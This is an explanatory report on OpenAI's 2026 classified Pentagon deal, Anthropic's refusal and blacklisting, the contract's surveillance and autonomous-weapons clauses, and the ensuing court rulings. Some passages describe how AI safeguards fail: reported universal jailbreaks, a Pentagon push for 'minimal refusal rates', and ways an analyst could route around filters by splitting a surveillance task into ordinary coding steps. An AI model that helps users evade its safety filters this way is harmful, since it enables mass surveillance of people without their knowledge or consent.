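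But the first payment is a poor measure of a classified contract's worth. Michael told Fortune that Anthropic had become "deeply embedded" in the department, partly because it sent engineers to work alongside its customers while other AI companies were less aggressive. The Pentagon was finding that such a supplier is hard to remove. Within days, The Decoder reported, the State Department and several other agencies had begun replacing Anthropic with OpenAI. They did so because of Trump's order and might well have chosen OpenAI anyway, but good relations with the administration were clearly an advantage that week.

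OpenAI has since gone further into defense. In the fall it hired Dan Driscoll, two months after he resigned as Army Secretary. *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes the hire as part of a "trend" toward defense projects. This expansion makes it harder to see the February deal as a reluctant public service, but it isn't evidence of what Altman was thinking in February, since a company's reasons for staying in a market can differ from its reasons for entering it.

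### The same terms for everyone

Altman's claim to have been helping Anthropic depends heavily on one request. OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer all AI companies the same terms, and "specifically" to try to resolve things with Anthropic. Altman made the first part of the request publicly when he announced the deal, and Axios reported that he was still pressing for it on Monday night. Michael told Fortune that he wanted to give every company "the same exact terms" because he needed more than one supplier. So the request was probably genuine, and the Pentagon at least said it agreed.

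How much Anthropic stood to gain from Altman's invitation to take OpenAI's terms depends on whether they were new. Asked if they were the ones Anthropic had rejected, Altman replied, "No, we had some different ones." Jeremy Lewin, a senior administration official responsible for foreign assistance, contradicted him on X, writing that OpenAI and xAI had accepted the same "compromise that Anthropic was offered, and rejected", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. If Lewin is right, Anthropic had already turned down what Altman was inviting it to take. Altman's account would mean that the Pentagon gave OpenAI concessions it had withheld from Anthropic, and that sharing them would have helped Anthropic.

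Lewin and Altman may have been describing different parts of the deal. According to a person familiar with the talks cited in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*, the Pentagon's last offer to Anthropic included some of the company's own language on surveillance and autonomy. But Anthropic thought the Pentagon could set that language aside. Lewin could reasonably call OpenAI's contract language the same compromise, while Altman could reasonably point to the technical safeguards that OpenAI would run itself, which he said he'd choose over documents if he could have only one. He thought Anthropic had concentrated on "specific prohibitions in the contract". Access to OpenAI's terms was of little use to a company that didn't trust technical safeguards to be sufficient.

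### "You don't get to weigh in on that"

At an all-staff meeting on Tuesday 3 March, Altman told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions," according to a person familiar with the meeting cited in NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions*. He said they might think the strike on Iran was good and the invasion of Venezuela bad, but "You don't get to weigh in on that." The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’* has the same words from a source familiar with the meeting, and CNBC reviewed a partial transcript.

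In NDTV's fuller version of the remark, Altman was passing on what the Pentagon had told him. It would listen to OpenAI's expertise about what the technology is suited to, but didn't want the company's opinion on whether a military action was a good idea. Out of context, the remark sounds like an employer telling his staff to keep quiet about a war. Techdirt objected that this arrangement leaves everything to Hegseth, who had just tried to ruin a company for setting conditions. That is a strong reason not to trust Hegseth, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's engineers should choose targets.

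On 5 March Dario Amodei repeated Anthropic's position that operational decisions belong to the military, and wrote that his two exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas". Altman nonetheless suggested at the staff meeting that Anthropic's trouble may have come partly from wanting a say in operations. He had already written on X that Anthropic "may have wanted more operational control than we did". The Pentagon gave a similar justification for blacklisting Anthropic, but Judge Lin later found no evidence for it.

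Altman's remarks rest on the principle that elected governments should have more power than companies. At the Morgan Stanley conference he said it was "bad for society" when companies abandon the democratic process because some people dislike whoever is in charge. He also said OpenAI would switch its service off if the Pentagon broke the contract, but not because OpenAI disagreed with a lawful military decision. Yet he pledged that OpenAI wouldn't take part in mass surveillance even if it became legal, because "it violates the Constitution", according to Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026). So he too would refuse the government something its own laws allowed, and deference to elected leaders can't fully explain why he signed and Dario didn't.

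Some evidence suggests that the conviction is real. OpenAI's leaders told staff on Friday that the hardest part of the deal for them was surveillance of foreigners, and Altman said the same in public the next day. He accepted that the military would do some of it, but said "I still don't like it" and that he didn't think the decision was up to him. Most of his critics were asking about surveillance of Americans, so he had little to gain by volunteering that surveillance of foreigners also made him uncomfortable.

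He also made the more practical argument to his staff that if somebody is going to supply the military, a company with safeguards is better than one without. He warned that Elon Musk's xAI could tell the Pentagon "we'll do whatever you want", according to Tom's Guide's *Leaked transcript*. But xAI had already agreed to any lawful use before OpenAI signed, and according to Axios its model wasn't seen as a full substitute for Claude. If OpenAI had held back, the Pentagon might have settled for a less careful supplier, or it might have found that it still needed Anthropic and resumed talks. OpenAI's signature made a return to talks less likely.

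### Dario Amodei's memo

In a 1,600-word memo to more than 2,000 employees, which The Information published on 4 March, Dario accused Altman of supporting Anthropic's red lines in public while agreeing to a contract that undermined them. He claimed that Altman was eroding public support for Anthropic to make it easier for the administration to punish the company, The Decoder reported. He estimated that safeguards like OpenAI's were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military use, partly because a model can't determine whether the data it is analyzing came from Americans or whether a human is checking its work.

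Dario also had a political explanation for why the administration preferred OpenAI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife had reportedly given $25 million to a political group supporting Trump, and Dario wrote that Anthropic had offered neither donations nor "dictator-style praise". Frenkel and colleagues give this some support, since their sources said Michael preferred Altman, who had courted the administration. But this would mainly explain the Pentagon's choice, because Brockman's donation might have made a deal easier to get without being the reason OpenAI wanted one.

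The accusation that Altman meant to help the government punish Anthropic is the weakest part of the memo. Metz reports that during his own talks with the Pentagon, Altman said it shouldn't designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. After signing, he called the designation "a very bad decision", and on 4 March LaRossa said OpenAI was working to have it removed. It would have been safer for Dario to write that Altman's talks made the punishment easier, whatever Altman intended.

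The day after the leak, Dario apologized for the memo's tone in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026). He said he had written it within a few hours of Trump's and Hegseth's posts and OpenAI's announcement, that it didn't reflect his "careful or considered views", and that it was out of date. He went further in an interview soon afterwards, saying "I want to completely apologise for this memo", according to The Economist's *Anthropic’s boss apologises for bashing Pentagon* (2026). He also suggested that OpenAI may have "improved" its terms since.

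He was trying to revive talks with Michael, and his investors wanted the dispute over, so the apology isn't a reliable guide to what he privately believed. He also didn't withdraw the claim that OpenAI had accepted a weaker deal on the Friday. He could say the terms may have improved and still think they were poor at first. He added that when some companies try to set a higher standard, others follow, which gives Anthropic credit for OpenAI's improvement. That explanation is very convenient for him, but it has some support, because OpenAI did strengthen its contract after people compared it unfavorably with Anthropic's position.

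### Would a peacemaker have signed that night?

The timing alone doesn't show whether Altman was trying to calm the dispute or profit from it, since he would have had reason to call the Pentagon that week either way. It does partly answer whether OpenAI would have acted the same way if Anthropic had kept its place, because by Altman's own account OpenAI wouldn't have acted as fast.

Altman argued against the blacklisting before it happened, but this is weaker evidence of sincere peacemaking than it seems, because OpenAI might be the next company to be labeled and so had its own reasons to object. Stronger evidence would have been an action against OpenAI's interests, such as refusing to sign until the Pentagon dropped the designation, or at least waiting over the weekend while Anthropic's position was still unclear. Hegseth's deadline applied to Anthropic, not to OpenAI. Altman said on X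 that OpenAI had "negotiated to make sure" other companies would get similar terms, but in its formal statement the company said only that it "asked", and the Pentagon went ahead with the designation five days later.

OpenAI's decision not to make help for Anthropic a condition of the deal can reasonably be defended. The Pentagon was unlikely to accept ultimatums from AI companies, and Altman might have lost the deal and earned OpenAI the same designation without helping anyone. OpenAI's comments about its rival are harder to defend. On Saturday, when Anthropic's designation had been announced but was not yet formal, OpenAI said its contract had more guardrails than Anthropic's and that other AI companies had "reduced or removed" theirs. The claim may be accurate, but it was an odd thing to publish during an effort to rescue Anthropic.

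Altman's Thursday memo is better evidence in his favor. He warned staff that the right course "may not 'look good' for us in the short term", so he expected criticism before he signed and went ahead anyway. An opportunist might also have decided that the Pentagon's business was worth a bad week, but he would probably have been less open with his employees about it.

The Friday signing is hardest to excuse because OpenAI was in a strong bargaining position. The Pentagon was about to lose the only AI supplier on its classified networks, which gave OpenAI unusual power to insist on good terms. A principled company might well sign at such a moment, but Altman could apparently have gotten more by holding out. On Monday, after the protests, he went back to Michael and got added language about commercially acquired data on Americans, the subject on which Anthropic's talks had just broken down. Anthropic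 had warned publicly about purchased data the day before he signed, so OpenAI either didn't take the warning seriously, which would be sloppy, as Altman said, or was willing to close the deal without addressing it, which would be opportunistic.

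## What does OpenAI's contract allow and forbid?

The contract lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for anything the law permits. Most of the limits OpenAI has published repeat laws and Pentagon policies that would apply anyway. The main exception is a sentence added in March about purchased data on Americans, which probably forbids some things the law allows. OpenAI announced no similar addition on autonomous weapons. It relies on technical safeguards for much of the protection it promises, and it hasn't published the terms that govern them.

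The public text consists of two paragraphs of the original contract and two sentences of the amendment, all from a statement OpenAI published on 28 February and updated on 2 March. The rest of the contract could strengthen or weaken these passages, so any reading of them is provisional.

### The clauses from February

The Pentagon may use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes", subject to applicable law, "operational requirements" and established safety and oversight protocols. Hegseth demanded this standard in his January memo, and it forbids nothing that is otherwise legal. "Applicable law" normally means the law in force when someone acts, so what the Pentagon may do under this clause would change if Congress changed the law.

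The contract bars the Pentagon from using the system "to independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control". A similar limit covers other high-stakes decisions that require a human's approval under the same rules. How much the contract forbids therefore depends on what those rules require. *All Lawful Use*, an anonymous guest post on Astral Codex Ten written in consultation with an expert in national security law, found no act of Congress specifically about autonomous weapons. The main rule is Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy under which commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive doesn't define "appropriate", which the government has called "a flexible term". A Pentagon lawyer could even argue that the directive requires only human judgment, not human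 control.

The weapons clause restates Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can change. The contract cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023, only when requiring thorough testing of AI before its use in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. That date might preserve the testing requirement if the Pentagon later replaced the directive. The ban on AI independently directing weapons has no date attached, so a new policy could narrow it.

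The surveillance paragraph is mostly a list of existing rules. When the Pentagon handles private information for intelligence work, it must comply with:

- the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches
- the National Security Act of 1947 and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA)
- Executive Order 12333, a presidential order on how intelligence agencies operate
- Pentagon directives that require "a defined foreign intelligence purpose"

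All of these bind the Pentagon regardless of its contract with OpenAI. The contract also restates existing law by barring use for domestic law enforcement except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of soldiers as police, and by other law.

One sentence in the paragraph probably added nothing to existing law, though it looks like a prohibition of OpenAI's own. It bars the Pentagon from using the system for "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities". (U.S. persons are, roughly, citizens, permanent residents and American companies.) Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* pointed out that almost any internal rule would make monitoring "constrained". The ending also ties the ban back to the same laws. The digital rights group EFF called such terms "weasel words" and wanted to know who decides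 what "unconstrained" means.

Congress can amend the two statutes, a president can replace the executive order and the Pentagon can rewrite its directives. OpenAI says none of this would loosen the contract, because it refers to the surveillance and weapons laws and policies "as they exist today". The published excerpts contain no such wording, and the years in the statutes' names don't exclude later amendments. OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan said the company intended lawful use to be judged by the law "at the time the contract is signed", but the expert Astral Codex Ten consulted thought this a highly unusual reading and doubted it would hold. An unpublished clause could settle the matter in OpenAI's favor, though it's hard to see why OpenAI wouldn't have published it.

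OpenAI has published no termination clause either. It says only that, "as with any contract", it could end the agreement if the government broke the terms. Tillipman (2026), a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, explains in *Military AI Policy by Contract* why a military supplier may not have that right. Under the standard federal purchasing rules, a supplier in a dispute usually has to keep working and seek money later. Many military AI deals are instead "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside those rules and give a supplier only the exit rights it negotiated.

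In March, OpenAI hadn't said which kind of agreement it had signed, but records in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) include a document dated 27 February that amends its prototype deal from July 2025. Tillipman identifies Anthropic's prototype deal from the same month as an other transaction agreement, so OpenAI's is probably the same type. That would make OpenAI's right to leave depend entirely on terms the public can't see. Even a generous right to leave has limited value, because the Pentagon would already have done whatever OpenAI objected to by the time OpenAI used it.

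### What changed in March

OpenAI added the new language to the February clauses without removing any of them.

| Subject | Published 28 February | Added 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | "all lawful purposes" | No change |
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of their private information, "as consistent with these authorities" | "Consistent with applicable laws", nobody may "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans |
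| Purchased data | No mention | The Pentagon "understands this limitation to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information" |
| Pentagon intelligence agencies | Must follow the listed laws and have a foreign intelligence purpose | OpenAI reports an assurance that agencies like the NSA won't use its services, but gives no contract wording |
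| Autonomous weapons | No independent direction of weapons where law or policy "requires human control" | No change |
| Termination | No clause published | No clause published |

The sentence on purchased data improves the contract because the Pentagon can no longer avoid the limit by arguing that data it bought isn't "private information" or that its monitoring is "constrained". The Pentagon believes it may lawfully buy and analyze such data, so this sentence is the part of the published language most likely to forbid something the law allows.

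How much surveillance the ban covers depends partly on its opening words, "consistent with applicable laws". They could simply reinforce the ban, or they could limit it to surveillance that is already unlawful. Tillipman leans toward the narrower reading because the rest of the contract also defines its limits by pointing to existing law, which the Pentagon interprets. A good argument for the broader reading is that the sentence on purchased data would have almost no effect if the ban covered only unlawful surveillance, and lawyers usually try to read a contract so that every part has some effect.

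The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" are a bigger weakness. An agency that taps an undersea cable to find foreign terrorists may also collect the messages of millions of Americans, and the government treats this as incidental and lawful. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) recounts a 2013 exchange in which Senator Ron Wyden asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir", and then "Not wittingly." Documents leaked by Edward Snowden a few months later showed that the NSA collected vast amounts of such data. Tillipman warns that "intentionally" may "swallow the prohibition" unless the contract defines domestic surveillance to include by-products that the user could foresee.

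Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, told The Intercept that the Pentagon might not count building dossiers from commercial databases as "surveillance." Carson isn't a neutral critic, since he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, and his reading is hard to reconcile with a sentence that explicitly mentions commercial data. But OpenAI could have prevented the argument by defining "surveillance." It could also have stated what the limitation prohibits, rather than what the Pentagon "understands" it to prohibit. Contradicting that stated understanding would embarrass the Pentagon, but officials sometimes change their interpretation of a text.

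The assurance about intelligence agencies would exclude some of the most likely users of OpenAI's models. Carson didn't believe it was in the contract, because it would bar the models from urgent intelligence work such as analysis for the Iran war. Altman said serving the agencies would require a "follow-on modification", and Mulligan wrote that she would want to work with the NSA "if the right safeguards were in place". Their remarks are consistent with both sides regarding the exclusion as temporary.

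### The safeguards OpenAI runs itself

OpenAI relies on other safeguards besides the contract's wording. It says it provides its models to the Pentagon only through the cloud and doesn't install them on "edge devices", such as the computer inside a drone. It also says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the layers of protection around a model. These include safety training, which teaches the model to refuse some requests, and classifiers, separate programs that look for forbidden uses. Engineers with security clearances work alongside military users, and OpenAI says cleared safety researchers are "in the loop".

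OpenAI says this arrangement will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. If it can do that on a classified network, it has an important advantage over Anthropic. Judge Lin found that Anthropic couldn't see what military users typed into Claude, so it had no direct way to notice a violation. Tillipman, who is skeptical of the contract's wording, thinks the safety stack may be the most meaningful protection on paper, because it can stop misuse as it happens.

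A filter could also enforce a limit that the contract doesn't contain. For example, OpenAI could train a model to refuse to profile Americans from purchased data, even if no clause forbade it. But the Pentagon could then complain that it had signed up for all lawful purposes and OpenAI was blocking one. Who would be right depends on contract language that hasn't been published. Astral Codex Ten reported that Boaz Barak, who works on safety and alignment at OpenAI, has suggested that the company may block some lawful uses. If so, Astral Codex Ten argued, it was strange that OpenAI didn't present this as central to its approach or show the clause that guaranteed it.

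The Pentagon's general attitude to refusals isn't encouraging. Tillipman reads Hegseth's demand for models "free from usage policy constraints" as covering filters as well as contract terms. The agency that buys for the civilian government has also proposed a clause that would stop AI systems from refusing work because of a supplier's "discretionary policies". Altman told his staff he hoped that having the best models would encourage the government to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". The quality of OpenAI's models therefore gives the safeguards some protection, but only while the Pentagon would rather tolerate them than switch to another supplier.

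The safeguards can also fail. Transformer noted that researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute reported finding universal jailbreaks, methods that reliably get around a model's refusals, for every system they tested. The 27 February document confirms that OpenAI will send engineers to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, but a few security-cleared engineers can't watch an organization with more than two million service members and nearly 800,000 civilian employees. According to The Intercept, the engineers' job is to help government employees set up and use the system. They might notice abuse, but it would be awkward for them to police the colleagues they had come to help.

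### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

One of the records that The Intercept sued for and published in September 2026 shows that the Pentagon wanted a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". A model that rarely refused requests would lack one of the main protections OpenAI had promised for classified work.

But the phrase appears in version P00003 of the 2025 prototype contract, not in the document of 27 February. A separate document shows that OpenAI agreed to a version of P00003 on 6 February, three weeks before the classified deal. The Intercept's description of the 27 February document mentions new language on engineers and oversight but no refusal clause. The records therefore don't show that OpenAI gave up control of refusals in the deal under which it replaced Anthropic.

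They don't clearly show that it did so on 6 February either. OpenAI's spokesman, Nate Evans, said the Pentagon had proposed the language in a draft, OpenAI had rejected it, and the signed contract doesn't include it. The Pentagon also called the document a draft. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, though, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. A Pentagon official blamed the confusion on "stray voltage or wires crossing".

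OpenAI's explanation is plausible. Agencies sometimes release the wrong documents, and Evans's denial was specific enough that the signed contract could disprove it. The explanation also fits what Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* reported about GenAI.mil, the platform for the Pentagon's whole staff. OpenAI accepted "all lawful uses" there but supplied the same ChatGPT that civilians use, with its standard guardrails, while Google and xAI removed some restrictions from their models. Still, the government's reversal came at a convenient moment, and only the signed P00003 would show whether the explanation is true.

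On either account, the Pentagon asked for fewer refusals. OpenAI may have won that argument in early February, but the Pentagon's preferences had probably not changed by 27 February, so OpenAI needed a clear contractual right to keep its filters. The 27 February document has a section titled "System Oversight", which the government blacked out entirely. That section may contain the right, or it may give the Pentagon oversight of OpenAI. The records from Google and xAI have no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified agreements, so this isn't yet a sign that OpenAI got better terms.

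### Profiles from purchased location data

Suppose the Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, buys the location histories of several million Americans' phones. An analyst uploads them and asks a model to work out where each owner lives, works and worships, and to write a profile of each one.

The purchase is realistic. The agency told Congress in 2021 that it buys smartphone location data in bulk and doesn't think it needs a warrant. The Supreme Court had ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* in 2018 that the government needs a warrant to get someone's location from a phone company. But the agency argued in a memo, quoted in Understanding AI's *The Pentagon’s bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained*, that the ruling doesn't cover data anyone can buy. The Pentagon treats the analysis as legal for now, but a court might eventually disagree, and then even a contract that allows any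 lawful use would forbid it.

Anthropic's restriction would forbid the request, whether or not it's legal, because it involves millions of people whom nobody suspects of anything. Anthropic was willing to let the NSA use Claude on classified material collected under FISA, according to New York Times reporting quoted by Transformer, but wanted a binding promise that the Pentagon wouldn't use it on unclassified commercial data. The restriction would have been hard to enforce, because if the analyst ignored it and Claude didn't refuse, Anthropic might never have found out.

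Under OpenAI's February wording, the analyst could probably have gone ahead. The agency would have needed a foreign intelligence purpose, but searching for foreign spies among the phone owners might have counted as one. OpenAI's staff insisted otherwise at the time. Barak said the agreement didn't permit analysis of bulk data bought from brokers, but when pressed he couldn't name the clause. Mulligan said the Pentagon had "no legal authority" for such work. That was wrong, and Wyden told The Intercept that the Pentagon had bought and analyzed Americans' location and browsing data "for years". If others at OpenAI shared Mulligan's belief, that might explain why the original contract didn't mention purchased data.

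An OpenAI spokesperson told The Verge, as quoted by Transformer, that the system couldn't be used to analyze Americans' data "in a bulk, open-ended, or generalized way". Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, replied that a statement with so many modifiers wasn't a complete prohibition. An agency could say that a search for spies was neither open-ended nor generalized, no matter how many people's movements it covered.

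On a plain reading, the contract with the March wording now forbids an order to profile millions of Americans, because the order is deliberate, uses commercially acquired data, and can fairly be described as "tracking". If the assurance about intelligence agencies is binding, the Defense Intelligence Agency shouldn't have access to the model anyway, but another part of the Pentagon could make the same request.

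A less obvious request would be harder to stop. The analyst might ask only for phones that had been near a foreign embassy. The model would still have to go through everyone's movements, but the agency could say it was looking for foreign agents and that any Americans it found were incidental. OpenAI's filters might or might not catch this. The analyst could also ask the model to write a program that finds where a phone spends most nights, which is an ordinary coding task, and then run the program on the data somewhere else. Anthropic's ban would be just as hard to enforce in that case, but the Pentagon could not excuse the search by calling the Americans incidental, at least if the contract named bulk commercial data as Anthropic wanted.

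### A drone swarm controlled from a data center

Suppose the Pentagon connects a model in a data center to a swarm of attack drones. An officer chooses an area and launches them. The model picks the individual targets and orders the strikes without anyone approving each one.

Anthropic's terms would forbid this use of the swarm because no human decides whom it attacks. OpenAI's clause would apply only if some law or policy required human control of the swarm. Pentagon officials could decide that the officer's choice of area and time was an "appropriate" level of human judgment, and then the clause wouldn't stop them. They would still have to test the system first.

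OpenAI says it is confident that its models can't power autonomous weapons under the deal, mainly because the deal restricts them to the cloud, which keeps them off the weapons themselves. Astral Codex Ten replied that an AI can steer a drone from far away, as a person can. The restriction does make many autonomous weapons impractical, because an enemy can jam a radio link, and one of the main reasons to want an autonomous drone is that it keeps working when the link fails. But it doesn't rule out a swarm sent against an enemy who can't jam the link.

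The remaining safeguard is OpenAI's filters. OpenAI could make its model refuse to order strikes, but a refusal would again raise the unresolved question of whether OpenAI may block a lawful use. In this respect, the protection against autonomous weapons is weaker than the protection against surveillance, because the March amendment added no language on weapons that OpenAI could cite.

In September, Evans told The Intercept that the signed agreement reflects a rule against using OpenAI's technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". He left out the published clause's condition about where policy requires human control. Either an unpublished clause is stricter than the published one or he was simplifying. The difference matters more as the Pentagon's plans for such weapons grow. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*,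 reports on guidance for a new command that Hegseth proposed this fall. Officials building it may well want to revise the policy on human control. Nobody can even agree on what "autonomous weapons" are, according to Tan (2026) in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

### OpenAI's claim to have done better than Anthropic

OpenAI said its agreement had "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments, including Anthropic's". It was comparing its terms with Anthropic's original contract, a higher bar than the terms Anthropic had just refused, and it qualified the claim with "based on what we know". In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, thezvi distinguishes the original contract, the Pentagon's proposed revision and OpenAI's deal, and notes that Anthropic was happy to continue under the original, which it believed preserved its red lines.

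OpenAI's claim may be right if "guardrails" means ways of catching and stopping misuse, because it has the cloud restriction, its own filters and cleared staff in addition to the contract. OpenAI also lists a third red line that Anthropic didn't, against high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. However, the published clause covers only decisions that existing rules already reserve for humans.

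If "guardrails" means things the Pentagon has promised not to do, Anthropic's terms were stronger. Transformer reports that a source told The Verge that every aspect of OpenAI's terms came down to whether a use was technically legal. The later amendment made that description too broad for purchased data, but it still fits the published weapons clause well. For most of the lawful uses that Anthropic's terms prohibited, OpenAI instead has a filter that it might be allowed to use.

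On surveillance, OpenAI answered that the Pentagon considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it, and that the contract made this explicit. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* points out that if the government thought all mass domestic surveillance was illegal, it had little reason to fight a company that wanted to ban it. This inference isn't conclusive, because the Pentagon objected to suppliers setting any rules, but Michael's own complaint supports it. In a post that Transformer quotes, he said Anthropic had wanted to stop the Pentagon from using "any *PUBLIC* database", so he evidently thought the Pentagon would lose something under the ban.

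Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked on national security at the Justice Department, saw two bad possibilities: OpenAI knew its red lines were "fake" and wrote the contract for public relations, or it understood the contract differently from the Pentagon. He told The Intercept that OpenAI could clear this up only by releasing the contract. The unpublished parts may also support OpenAI's account and the government won't let it release them, though Mulligan didn't give that as the reason. After promising a fuller explanation of the terms, she told one critic, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with you."

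OpenAI and the Pentagon still haven't published:

- the full agreement of 27 February, including the "System Oversight" section
- any clause that gives OpenAI control of its safety stack, or that decides who wins when a filter blocks a lawful request
- any clause that fixes the relevant laws and policies as they stood at signing
- the wording, if there is any, that keeps the NSA and other Pentagon intelligence agencies from using the models
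- definitions of "surveillance", "tracking" and "monitoring"
- the terms for ending the contract and settling disputes
- the signed version of P00003

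## What did refusing cost Anthropic, and what did the courts decide?

Anthropic was shut out of Pentagon work because it refused, losing an agreement worth up to $200 million. The company told a court that the government's wider punishment could cost it billions of dollars more. Judge Lin blocked most of that punishment within a month and ruled in August that it was illegal, but she left the Pentagon free to take its business elsewhere. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation that Hegseth had made under a different law.

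### What the government ordered

Trump gave his order to federal agencies on Truth Social on 27 February. He cited no law and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic didn't help during the six-month phase-out. Agencies with little or no role in defense obeyed at once. According to the August ruling of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to use it that Saturday, and the Treasury announced the following Monday that it was ending all use of Anthropic's products.

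Hegseth posted on X a little over an hour after Trump. He directed the Pentagon to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and wrote that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this barred a company that sold boots to the army from buying Claude for its accountants. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorized such a ban. But by late August Hegseth hadn't withdrawn it, and the lawyers had refused to agree to an injunction against it.

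Hegseth invoked two laws on 3 March, so the formal designation came in two versions. The older law, part of the defense authorization act for 2011, lets the Pentagon keep a supplier out of its national security systems, such as those for intelligence or commanding forces, if there is a risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert them. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader because it covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. Neither law applies to contractors' business outside their Pentagon work.

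| Measure | Legal basis | Whom it bound | Latest ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's order, 27 February | None cited | Every federal agency | Lin ruled it unlawful on 27 August |
| Hegseth's ban on dealing with Anthropic, 27 February | None, as the government concedes | Every company doing business with the military | Lin ruled it unlawful on 27 August |
| Designation under the 2011 law, 3 March | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The Pentagon and its contractors, for national security systems | Lin ruled it unlawful on 27 August |
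| Designation under the 2018 law, 3 March | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | The Pentagon and its contractors, for Pentagon information systems | The D.C. Circuit upheld it on 25 September |

There was little precedent for using either law this way. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements", and Lin named no earlier target of the 2011 law in the 59-page ruling. Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, calls the 2018 law "rarely used". Anthropic called the government's actions "unprecedented and unlawful" when it sued, according to CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"*. Anthropic was an unlikely target because it is an American company that the Pentagon had cleared for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting.

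### Two lawsuits

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Challenges to a designation under the 2018 law must go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic contested that designation there and everything else before Lin in San Francisco.

On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction blocking Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the designation under the 2011 law until she could decide the case. It took effect on 2 April, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a law firm's summary on Wiley Connect. The government appealed that day to the Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from California, but didn't ask for an emergency stay. The two sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

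The D.C. Circuit was less sympathetic to Anthropic, and on 8 April it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the Pentagon's supply of AI "during an active military conflict", as quoted in Clearinghouse's history of the case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It agreed to expedite the case and heard arguments on 19 May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth at all. They suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's lack of trust in the vendor were reason enough for his decision.

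### Lin's ruling

Roger Parloff reported for Lawfare that Lin decided her case on 27 August without a trial because both sides agreed that the written record was sufficient. To win its free speech claim under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial reason for the government's actions. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same without that speech.

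The government argued that a company bargaining over a contract isn't engaged in protected speech. It also said the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the terms without commenting publicly.

Lin rejected both arguments. Anthropic was speaking about the proper limits on the government's use of AI, which in her view is a matter of public concern even in a negotiation. The restrictions themselves had applied for two years, and nobody in the government's records mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute was in the newspapers. Hegseth then accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael complained of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" in his memo justifying the designation.

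This is strong evidence of retaliation, but some of the record points the other way. Lin read "strong-arm", a word both Trump and Hegseth used, as a complaint about public pressure, but Trump went on to accuse Anthropic of trying to make the Pentagon "obey their Terms of Service", which sounds more like a complaint about the contract. Michael's memo also put the contract terms first in its account of how the risk had grown. And the government had tolerated Anthropic's public advocacy of AI safety for years and acted only after the company refused its terms. Officials evidently resented both the refusal and the publicity. It is hard to know whether they would have done the same if Anthropic had refused silently, but the government had the burden of proving that they would have, and Lin found that it hadn't done so.

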